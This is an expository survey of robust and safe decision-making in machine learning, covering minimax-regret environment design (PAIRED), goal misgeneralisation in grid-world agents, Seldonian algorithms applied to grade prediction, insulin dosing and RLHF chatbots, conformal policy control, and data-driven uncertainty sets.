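With three speeds and three floors, a designer can read the largest regret from a table, but a simulator may have billions of settings, and the learner's regret in each changes as it learns. Dennis and colleagues call the problem of choosing which settings to train on unsupervised environment design. Domain randomisation samples them at random. A designer preparing for the worst case would instead train an adversary, a second network that picks settings in which the learner scores badly. In mazes, such an adversary can easily succeed by walling off the goal.

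Their own method, PAIRED, uses three neural networks. One builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls. Two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try to solve it several times. The method estimates the protagonist's regret as

best return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist

Training adjusts the protagonist to reduce regret, and the antagonist and the maze builder to increase it. Neither solver can earn a reward in a maze with no route to the goal, so the builder gains nothing from making one. If solvers earn more for finishing quickly, the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The mazes therefore tend to get harder as the protagonist improves.

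Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if no network can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the antagonist and the builder cannot do better by changing theirs together. They acknowledge that training several networks against each other may never reach that state.

When a task has a clear difference between success and failure, minimax regret can also be proved to select a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that scores within each class differ by less than G, the gap between the worst success and the best failure. This policy's regret is always below G, because its result is in the same class as the best policy's in every environment. A policy that fails where another could succeed has a regret of at least G there, so minimax regret rules it out.

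Averaging does not have this property. In another of their examples, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments, which counts as success, and five other policies average 80. This can happen if each of the five scores 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the environments, the reliable policy never has the highest average, because at least one of the others averages 80 or more. A defender of averages could reply that if failing is worse than the scores imply, the designer should change the scores.

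Dennis and colleagues trained policies on generated mazes and tested them on mazes designed by people. They gave each method 50 trials per maze.

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

They also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot while an adversary pushed on its joints, raising the limit on the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and held it there, while under PAIRED the task stayed feasible. This is good evidence that an unrestricted worst case can prevent learning. It is weaker evidence against a worst case with well-chosen limits, which is how advocates of robust optimisation would normally use it. A policy that solves 18% of its trials in a maze is also far from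 safe.

Low regret can also be unattainable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that training then stalls. In their T-maze example, a correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns −1. A learner that cannot tell which way to go averages 0, while a policy that knows gets 1, so the learner has an unavoidable regret of 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so even a policy that never solves them has a regret of only 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep presenting T-mazes, where the learner cannot improve, and the learner may never master the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule that selects a minimax regret policy that also acts sensibly in the remaining environments. Policies trained with their algorithm kept improving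 where those from ordinary regret-based training had stopped.

### How training can instil a proxy goal

A learned policy in a new environment may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied whether the choice of training objective can prevent it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

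In one example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. The reward is correct, since the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else. But in almost every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a policy that heads for the corner earns nearly as much as one that heads for the cheese, and training could produce either. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most training environments but very different behaviour in some others.

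Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each environment a level. A level is uninformative if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is revealing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. The remaining levels are uninformative. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

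Their first theorem concerns training that maximises the average return and stops within ε of the best possible average. With returns between 0 and 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment
- falls more than βC short of the best average return for the true goal in deployment.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and does so harmfully in the revealing levels. It loses nothing in the uninformative levels and at most 1 in the revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, if 1% of training levels are revealing, all deployment levels are revealing and C is 0.9, the policy loses on average at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy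 exists. Whether training finds it depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to favour.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret in any level is within ε of the minimum achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in every level and the minimum is 0. The trained policy then has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return for every mixture must satisfy this regret condition.

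Both theorems allow an error of ε, but the second requires much more of training. A policy with an average regret of 0.01 might have a regret of 1 in 1% of levels, which the second theorem excludes by assumption. The second theorem identifies an objective that would prevent goal misgeneralisation, but does not show that training can achieve it.

The guarantee also weakens when the policy cannot observe everything relevant about its level. The permitted shortfall then grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of levels and the unavoidable regret in deployment. In the T-maze example, this difference is 1 if the policy is deployed only in ordinary mazes. The most reward available in those mazes is 0.9, so even a policy that got no reward would meet the guarantee.

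### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three simulated worlds, each a grid of 13 by 13 squares with random walls.

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The true goal is the cheese and the proxy goal is the top-left corner. Levels with the cheese elsewhere are revealing.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The true goal is the cheese and the proxy goal is a dish. Levels that separate the two are revealing.
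- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time on them.

The experiments varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the resulting policies on revealing levels. Domain randomisation stood in for training on average return, and two later methods related to PAIRED stood in for training on minimax regret. One of these, prioritised level replay, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, although in the main experiments these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

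Both methods require a value for the best possible return on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an exact value, which they could compute because the mazes are simple, and an estimate, the highest return achieved on that level so far in training.

| Grid world | Domain randomisation | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Fails until the share is about 10% | All succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
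| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Some succeed at shares where domain randomisation fails |
| Keys and Chests | Fails until the share is about 10% | ACCEL succeeds with exact regret, but does worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. The failures were goal misgeneralisation, since policies trained by domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly by the proxy goal on revealing levels.

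Longer training did not always close the gap between domain randomisation and the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were revealing, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after its first 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps gave less protection than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took nearly twice as long for the same number of steps, but this adds much less time than a sevenfold increase in steps.

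The percentages are specific to these worlds. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encouraged the proxy goal by encoding the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded each once, every method was fairly robust, even at small shares. Maps of individual policies in Cheese in the Corner also show blind spots, where a policy fails for certain positions of the cheese but succeeds for most others. A policy that met the second theorem's condition would have no blind spots.

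The failure in Keys and Chests shows a weakness in estimating regret from experience. Suppose a mouse could open three chests on some level, but has never opened more than one there and still opens one. Its true regret is about two chests, but its estimated regret is zero, so the mouse seems to have nothing left to learn from the level. Revealing levels are especially prone to this error because they contain few chests and a mouse is unlikely to do well on them by luck. ACCEL then made the problem worse because it multiplies the levels it selects, and it filled its store using biased estimates.

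### The plain worst case in the same worlds

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can maximise the worst-case value and still achieve no more than that value in deployment, even where much more is possible. If some level is unsolvable, the worst-case value is zero, and a policy that ignores the cheese in every level is as good as any other by this standard.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed the regret-based methods to select levels with the lowest return. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes came to make up about 80% of the stored training levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels that the simulator generates. The resulting policies failed even on ordinary levels. They think this was mainly because the learner received no reward on the selected levels and so had nothing to learn from.

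Leaving unsolvable mazes out of the uncertainty set would also make the worst case a useful objective here, at least in theory. The mouse's reward shrinks by 0.1% for each step of delay, and no solvable maze on this grid needs more than 128 steps, so the best policy earns at least 0.88 in every solvable maze. A policy with the best worst-case value over those mazes would therefore have to reach the cheese at least 88% of the time in each one, wherever the cheese was. With regret, the designer does not have to identify the unsolvable levels in advance. Identifying them is easy in a small maze but could be very hard for a robot in a city.

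The positive results depend on two further assumptions. First, training must be able to reach revealing levels, although the designer need not know which they are. When the training mixture contained none, ACCEL still succeeded if its random changes could move the cheese away from the corner. But if the cheese is in the corner in every maze the designer can generate, a mouse that seeks the corner has zero regret, and minimising regret cannot correct it. Second, the reward must be right in the revealing levels, which are often the unusual cases a designer has thought about least. If the mouse is mistakenly rewarded for reaching an empty corner, training on more of these levels will strengthen the proxy goal.

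## The case for limiting undesirable behaviour directly from data

Worst-case, regret and CVaR rules all change how an algorithm scores solutions. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues proposed keeping the scoring unchanged and adding a separate limit on undesirable behaviour. The algorithm must use data to check that a solution meets this limit before returning it. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published a fuller version in *Science*, titled *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

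Thomas and colleagues want the designer of a machine learning algorithm to do the statistical work, so that the user only has to describe the behaviour to avoid. For example, a doctor who wants to adjust insulin doses can recognise dangerously low blood sugar, but probably can't tell which of many possible dosing rules would cause it. Thomas and colleagues don't offer certainty, because they think it is generally impossible to guarantee that a learned system will never misbehave.

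### A limit on the algorithm instead of the solution

The user specifies a measure g and a probability δ. The measure is positive for a solution whose behaviour is unacceptable and zero or negative otherwise. If h(θ) is the amount of undesirable behaviour and ε is the threshold, then g(θ) = h(θ) − ε. The probability δ is the largest chance of an unacceptable solution that the user will tolerate. Let D be the data, a the learning algorithm and a(D) the solution it returns. The algorithm must satisfy

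Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm with this property Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A user can set several such limits, each with its own δ. Finding the algorithm that performs best within these limits would be ideal but is usually intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the limits but only has to attempt to do well on the main objective.

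D is the only random quantity in the formula. If many users each collected a fresh data set from the same source and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of them would get an unacceptable solution.

A given solution either meets the limit or doesn't, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1. Requiring a solution to be safe with probability 1 − δ therefore reduces to choosing from the set of safe solutions, which nobody knows.

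A limit on the chance of returning an unsafe solution has to account for the algorithm's search through many solutions. Allowing every solution that passes a safety check on the data at 95% confidence does not do this. Suppose that 100 solutions are all unsafe and that each has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the algorithm may well return it.

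The user can also build a second probability into g. For a program that classifies tumours, g could be positive whenever the program labels more than 0.1% of malignant tumours benign. The 0.1% limits the finished program's error rate on malignant tumours, while δ limits the probability that unlucky training data produce a program that exceeds that rate.

### How this differs from a chance constraint

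Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in the 1950s, for problems in which no solution is acceptable in every case. A chance constraint has the form

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here W is the environment the solution will operate in, drawn at random from a distribution that the user normally has to know. Suppose the warehouse robot's fast speed causes at most one collision an hour on dry and wet floors but three on ice. A user who demands at most one collision an hour with probability 0.90 can accept this speed if the probability of ice is 0.05, but not if it is 0.15.

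The two formulas look alike, but a chance constraint restricts solutions and uses a probability over future environments, whereas a Seldonian constraint restricts algorithms and uses a probability over the data. The robot's owner could define g as average collisions per hour minus one and supply recorded trips. The owner wouldn't need to know how often the warehouse freezes, because the records reflect this, provided they come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

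Some chance constraints need less knowledge of the distribution. One kind must hold for every distribution in a known set, much as in distributionally robust optimisation, and another uses samples in place of a known distribution. Robust optimisers can also use data to obtain a high-probability guarantee. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this work, including its use of data, but object that it usually assumes convex problems or particular families of distributions, which rules out the learning tasks they had in mind.

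### From data to a solution, or to none

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps.

1. It splits the data at random into two parts. In the regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, 20% goes to choosing a solution and 80% to testing it.
2. Using only the smaller part, it selects one candidate that it expects to perform well and to pass the test.
3. Using only the larger part, it computes an upper bound U on g for this candidate. The method of calculation ensures that the true value exceeds U with probability at most δ.
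4. If U is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen for looking good on some data will usually look better on those data than it is. In the second step, the algorithm must also allow for uncertainty in the test. One version doubles the predicted margin that the test will add, since a candidate that only just meets the limit would often fail.

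The algorithm makes an error only if the candidate is unacceptable (g > 0) and still passes the test (U ≤ 0). Then U < g, so the upper bound has failed, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument holds for any candidate chosen without the test data, so a poor selection method can't weaken the guarantee, though it can make the algorithm return nothing more often or return a solution that performs badly.

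For a numerical example, suppose that the robot uses a detector to spot people in camera images. The owner accepts a detector that misses at most 5% of people, and sets δ = 0.05. On held-out images of people, the candidate misses 2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true rate:

average + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of images and b is the range of possible values, which is 1 because each image is either a miss (1) or not (0). With 1,000 images, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. An alternative is Student's t-test, which uses the standard deviation s of the results:

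average + t s / √m

For 1,000 images, s is 0.14 and t, which depends on δ and m, is about 1.65, so the margin is only 0.7 points.

| Images | Method | Upper bound on miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hoeffding | 5.9% | No Solution Found |
| 4,000 | Hoeffding | 3.9% | Detector returned |
| 1,000 | t-test | 2.7% | Detector returned |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution with a known range, whereas the t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true here. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. They point out that scientists accept such tests even in high-risk medical research, and that the stricter bounds may need an impractical amount of data. In one synthetic problem, their Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 records to return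 a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

The approximation can fail badly for rare events in small samples. A detector that misses 6% of people has a 16% chance of missing none in 30 images. The standard deviation and the upper bound would then both be zero, and the detector would pass. The true chance of accepting this detector is therefore about three times the 5% the owner specified.

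The framework defines "No Solution Found" as an acceptable output, which makes sense if a tested solution is already in use and can stay in place. Thomas and colleagues admit that the framework may not suit applications in which some new decision is unavoidable. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also be Seldonian, so an algorithm's usefulness depends on how often it returns a solution from a realistic amount of data, which their experiments examine.

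### Predicting students' grades

The data cover 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms used each student's scores on nine entrance exams to predict their average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4. Thomas and colleagues defined undesirable behaviour as a difference between the average prediction errors for women and for men. A program may predict higher grades for one group if that group earns them, but it shouldn't systematically overrate one group and underrate the other. They set the limit at 0.05 grade points and δ at 0.05.

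Each student's grade was predicted by a model trained on data from all the other students. A negative number in the table means that predictions for women were too low relative to those for men.

| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
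| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm always returned a solution, with slightly higher squared error than the standard methods. The soft constraint did about as well with λ = 1, but the method includes no rule for choosing 1 over 0.1.

The experiment shows that ordinary methods can treat groups differently on real data and that a user can limit this with little loss in performance. It gives little information about how often the algorithm fails, because any two of the 43,303 training sets were identical except for one student in each, so the experiment is close to a single trial.

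A second experiment is a better test of the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. One definition, demographic parity, requires a classifier to predict success for similar proportions of men and women, and they allowed a difference of up to 15 percentage points. For each definition and each size of training set, they drew 250 training sets at random and evaluated the resulting classifiers on other students.

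The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Standard classifiers usually broke it, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods for training fair classifiers, each broke it under at least one definition of fairness. Some of these comparisons are harsh because neither method was built for all five definitions, but both often returned unfair classifiers from small data sets even under definitions they were built for. The Seldonian algorithms avoided this partly by returning no classifier when data were scarce, and their classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

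### Adjusting insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to stop their blood sugar from rising too high, but too much insulin can cause confusion, coma or death. The experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The dose came from a standard formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

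Doctors must tune CF and CR for each patient. With a reading of 132, a target of 108, a 60-gram meal, CF = 12 and CR = 10, the dose is (132 − 108)/12 + 60/10 = 8 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 9.1 units.

In the simulation, a doctor specified ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day the patient used a random pair from these ranges and ate three meals of random size at random times. The algorithm could then narrow the choice to one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original. The objective penalised both high and low blood sugar. The constraint was that a measure of low blood sugar must be no worse than under the doctor's original ranges, with δ = 0.05.

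With only 27 candidates, the algorithm didn't need to split its data. It estimated the effect of each region mainly from the days on which the patient's settings fell inside that region. It then computed 28 bounds, one for each region and one for the original treatment, each with an error probability of δ/28. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their error probabilities, δ, so all 28 hold together with probability at least 0.95. The bounds came from t-tests, so this guarantee is also approximate.

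Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm and compared the results with those of the same algorithm without the constraint. With little data, the unconstrained algorithm often made low blood sugar worse, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made it worse. It sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after about five months. It began to return solutions frequently at around 75 days, about when the unconstrained algorithm's failure rate fell to 5%, so the guarantee added little delay.

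Zero failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the failure rate for this simulated patient is low, since a true rate above about 1.5% would probably have produced at least one. The failure rate also stayed well below 5% in smaller experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials per patient for each of several constraints.

The algorithm limits only the behaviour that the user defines as undesirable. For example, the new treatments often increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint didn't limit. When Thomas and colleagues instead prohibited any increase in that time, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 regions either broke the new limit or made the main objective worse.

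The guarantee also does not cover the period of data collection. The doctor's ranges included settings that often caused dangerously low blood sugar, and the simulated patient had to try them. The constraint compares the new treatment with the original mixture of settings, so a treatment can pass and still be dangerous if the original mixture was worse.

### Training language models under a limit

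*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train them. People compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns from these comparisons to score any response, and training then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, learns one score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. It maximises the average helpfulness score while trying to keep the average harmfulness score at or below zero, but it does not guarantee that the finished chatbot will meet this limit.

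The new method adds a held-out test. Chittepu and colleagues define

g(θ) = average of C(x, y) − τ

C is the learned cost, x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response and τ is the user's threshold. To make the chatbot likely to pass, they train it under a stricter limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

The factor K depends on δ and the sample sizes. After training, the chatbot answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives the upper bound. If the chatbot fails, the developer can keep using the earlier one.

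They tried the method on three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times on 1,000 resampled prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 chatbots passed the test and met the limit on a large separate data set.

This result is consistent with the guarantee but not strong evidence for it. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. The test also never rejected a chatbot, so the trials show that the stricter training worked on this problem, but not that the test catches unsafe chatbots.

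In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model at five thresholds. The method met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single trial.

In a further test, GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It preferred the new method's response for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness the figures were 46 and 29, a gap that could be due to chance. On these prompts, at least, the safety limit doesn't seem to have made the chatbot less helpful.

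### What a limit on the average cost covers

The guarantee for language models applies to the average cost across prompts and responses. If 99 responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 100, the average is −3.95, which meets a threshold of zero even though one response is very harmful. A user who cares about individual responses needs a different g, such as the proportion of responses whose cost exceeds some level.

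The framework allows this, but showing that a harm is rare takes a lot of data. Even if no test prompt led to a harmful response, showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of responses are harmful would take about 1.5 million prompts using Hoeffding's inequality. It would take about 3,000 using an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes.

The costs also come from a learned model, so the test can't detect a harm that the model misses. The threshold is also a problem, because the cost model learns only which of two responses to the same prompt is worse. Adding 10 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged, so they don't determine where zero lies. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

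This weakens one of the framework's main attractions. A university can interpret a limit of 0.05 grade points, and a doctor can judge how many minutes of low blood sugar are acceptable, but it is hard to say what an average cost of −4 means. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the sampled ones, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Regulating a policy that already exists

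A Seldonian algorithm usually accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead look for a compromise between an old policy known to be safe enough and a new policy that may perform better. The user chooses α, the largest acceptable expected loss, where loss measures constraint violations. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, the loss could measure false claims.

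Records from the safe policy show how much loss different actions cause. They can also be used to estimate the loss of the new policy, because the system knows how likely each policy is to take each action:

expected loss of new policy = average over the safe policy's records of (new probability / old probability) × loss

If the new chatbot is five times as likely as the old one to give a certain answer, each record of that answer counts five times. The method caps this ratio at β, which restricts the new policy where it differs most from the old one. The deployed policy is almost the same as the old policy when β is very small and almost the same as the new one when β is large. At deployment, the system generates possible actions and randomly rejects some to stay within the limit.

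Choosing β raises the same difficulty as choosing among many solutions. If the system estimated the loss for every β and took the boldest one that looked acceptable, it would favour values whose loss happened to be underestimated. Prinster and colleagues instead search from cautious values to bold ones, add a safety margin to each estimate, and require every value tried to meet the limit. Earlier methods of this type, known as conformal risk control, assumed that moving a setting in one direction could never increase the loss. The new proof replaces this assumption with conditions on how smooth the losses are and how stable the chosen setting is when the data change slightly, and it also requires the loss to have an upper bound.

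They tested their methods on medical question answering, on choosing which data to collect and on designing biological molecules. They report that the methods controlled risk in all three tasks, and that moderate limits sometimes improved the search for molecules because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that nobody could make.

The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most α, where the expectation is also over the random draw of the data used to choose β. This is different from a Seldonian guarantee, and neither implies the other. Suppose the loss is the proportion of false answers and the user wants at most 5%. A procedure that produces a chatbot with no false answers from 90% of data sets and one with 40% false answers from the other 10% has an expected loss of 4%, so it satisfies α = 0.05. But it breaks the limit for 10% of data sets, so it isn't Seldonian with δ = 0.05.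 Conversely, a procedure that gives 4% false answers for 95% of data sets and 100% for the rest is Seldonian with δ = 0.05, but its expected loss is 8.8%, which is above α.

A company that calibrates many systems separately is in the same position as the call centre, so expected loss is a sensible measure for it. A hospital that calibrates one dosing program for one patient has more reason to want a limit that holds with high probability, and a bound on how bad the outcome can be when the loss exceeds that limit.

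## Can the user define a set that contains the true environment?

Robust optimisation guarantees its worst-case result only if the uncertainty set contains the true environment. Thomas and colleagues doubt that users can usually ensure this. They claim that "most (but not all)" robust algorithms perform poorly unless the user can define a small set of environments that contains the true one with high probability. They give this as an example of the detailed knowledge that robust methods require, but offer no experiment to support it. They consider the trade-off between performance and harm a more serious problem.

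Their introduction makes the stronger claim that robust methods require knowledge of the distribution the data came from. This is too strong, because the worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities and a designer can build an uncertainty set from samples of an unknown distribution. The hedged version is harder to dismiss, because its two requirements conflict. A set of every conceivable environment contains the true one but usually guarantees almost nothing, and shrinking the set enough to give a useful guarantee may exclude the true environment.

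### A corridor that nobody listed

Suppose the warehouse owner sends the robot through a crowded corridor, which is not one of the three floors the designer included. People keep stepping in front of the slow robot, and it stops each time.

| Speed | Worst result on the listed floors | Result in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picked Slow, with a guarantee of 5 deliveries an hour. In the corridor, Slow makes none, so the guarantee fails and Slow is the worst of the three choices. If the designer had listed the corridor, the worst results for the three choices would have been 1, 2 and 0, and the rule would have picked Medium, with a guarantee of 2. The designer cannot tell from the original calculation that an environment is missing.

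The guarantee is true if the set contains the true environment, but this condition is not necessary. On a damp floor, where each speed's result falls between its results on dry and wet floors, Slow still makes 5 deliveries an hour even though the designer never listed dampness. The main reply to Thomas and colleagues depends on this distinction between a sufficient condition and a necessary one.

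### Ranges, records and predictions

The simplest way to build a set is to ask an expert for a range for each unknown quantity. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Robust Optimization Using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets*, point out that this ignores past data. A designer who has data could instead include every outcome close to a past one, or every weighted average of past outcomes, but neither set includes anything very different from the past.

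Both approaches also leave out information about the case at hand. Tulabandhula and Rudin give the example of an ice cream parlour that must order its daily supplies. A set that covers sales on every day of the year is wasteful in winter, because the parlour would have to prepare for the largest possible summer demand. A model that predicts sales from the weather allows a much smaller set for each day. One of their methods estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of sales in the given conditions and includes everything between them. Another includes the predictions of every model that fits the past data well, with a margin around each, because models that fit equally well may predict different sales for tomorrow.

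The first approach assumes only that the records are independent draws from the same distribution, which may take any form. A decision often depends on several unknowns, and the set must then contain the true values of all of them. If each of ten intervals misses its true value 5% of the time, at least one of them could miss up to 50% of the time. To guarantee a joint failure rate of at most 5% without further assumptions, each interval must miss at most 0.5% of the time, so it must be wider.

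Guarantees of this kind can require a lot of data. Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, report that one earlier method needs at least 240,000 validation records to guarantee that a constraint holds for 90% of new cases. Their own set includes every outcome for which the prediction model's loss would be below some limit. In experiments on synthetic data, the radius of this set was up to ten times smaller than other methods needed for the same guarantees. Their stronger guarantees assume that the unknown quantities are independent of each other once the predictors are known, which would be false for, say, delays on two corridors blocked by the same crowd.

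### Confidence regions for a sequential problem

A confidence region is a set that a designer computes from data by a method that captures the truth with a stated probability. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer needs a region for the transition probabilities of every state and action. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard version, which includes every distribution p over next states that satisfies

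‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) ln(S A 2^S / δ) )

Here p̄ contains the observed frequencies, n is the number of records for that state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the acceptable probability that at least one region excludes the true distribution. The distance on the left is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. A radius of 0.1 therefore means that, in the worst case, at most 5 percentage points of probability move from some next states to others.

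With 20 states, 3 actions and δ = 0.05, a radius of 0.1 requires about 4,200 records for each state-action pair, or about 250,000 in all. With 200 states, it requires about 29,600 for each pair, or nearly 18 million in all. Most of the increase per pair comes from the term 2^S, which is the number of possible groups of next states. The term appears because the region must protect against an error in the probability of every such group.

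Many of those errors would not affect the decision. If the designer knows how the states rank from best to worst, only errors that make good states look too likely can inflate the estimated value. Petrik and Russell show that the term 2^S then becomes S. With 200 states, this reduces the requirement to about 2,900 records for each state and action. The resulting set is too small to be a confidence region for the transition probabilities, but it still gives a valid lower bound on the value.

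### Wasserstein balls

When the unknown is a whole distribution, a designer can take the recorded data as a first estimate and include every distribution within some distance of it. Which distributions this includes depends on how the designer measures distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the designer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, the set contains only distributions that give positive probability to each recorded value. If the true distribution is continuous, like that of a temperature, it gives zero probability to any exact value, so the set can never contain it.

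They use the Wasserstein distance instead. If we picture a distribution as a pile of sand, the distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. A Wasserstein ball around the recorded data contains both continuous and discrete distributions.

This distance also limits the damage when the true distribution is just outside the ball, provided performance changes gradually with the environment. Suppose a solution's result changes by at most L for each unit of change in the environment. A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein implies that its average result then changes by at most L for each unit of Wasserstein distance. If the true distribution is a distance d beyond the edge of the ball, the true average is at most Ld worse than the guarantee. With L = 2 and d = 0.5, a guarantee of 5 deliveries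 an hour would fall to 4. The bound helps less with the crowded corridor, which is not close to anything the designer listed.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn calculate how large the ball must be to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − β. For n independent records of d quantities, with d at least 3 and n large enough, the radius is

( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂ n) )^(1/d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how quickly the distribution's tails fall off, and the formula assumes that extreme values are very rare. The radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times as much in 3 dimensions and 1,024 times as much in 10. A designer with 1,000 records of ten quantities, such as floor grip, light level and load weight, would need over a million records to halve the radius.

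Records leave most of a high-dimensional space empty. To have a record within about a tenth of a unit of every point, a designer needs about 10 records along a line of length 1, but about 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The true distribution puts probability in the gaps between records, and that probability has to be moved to a record.

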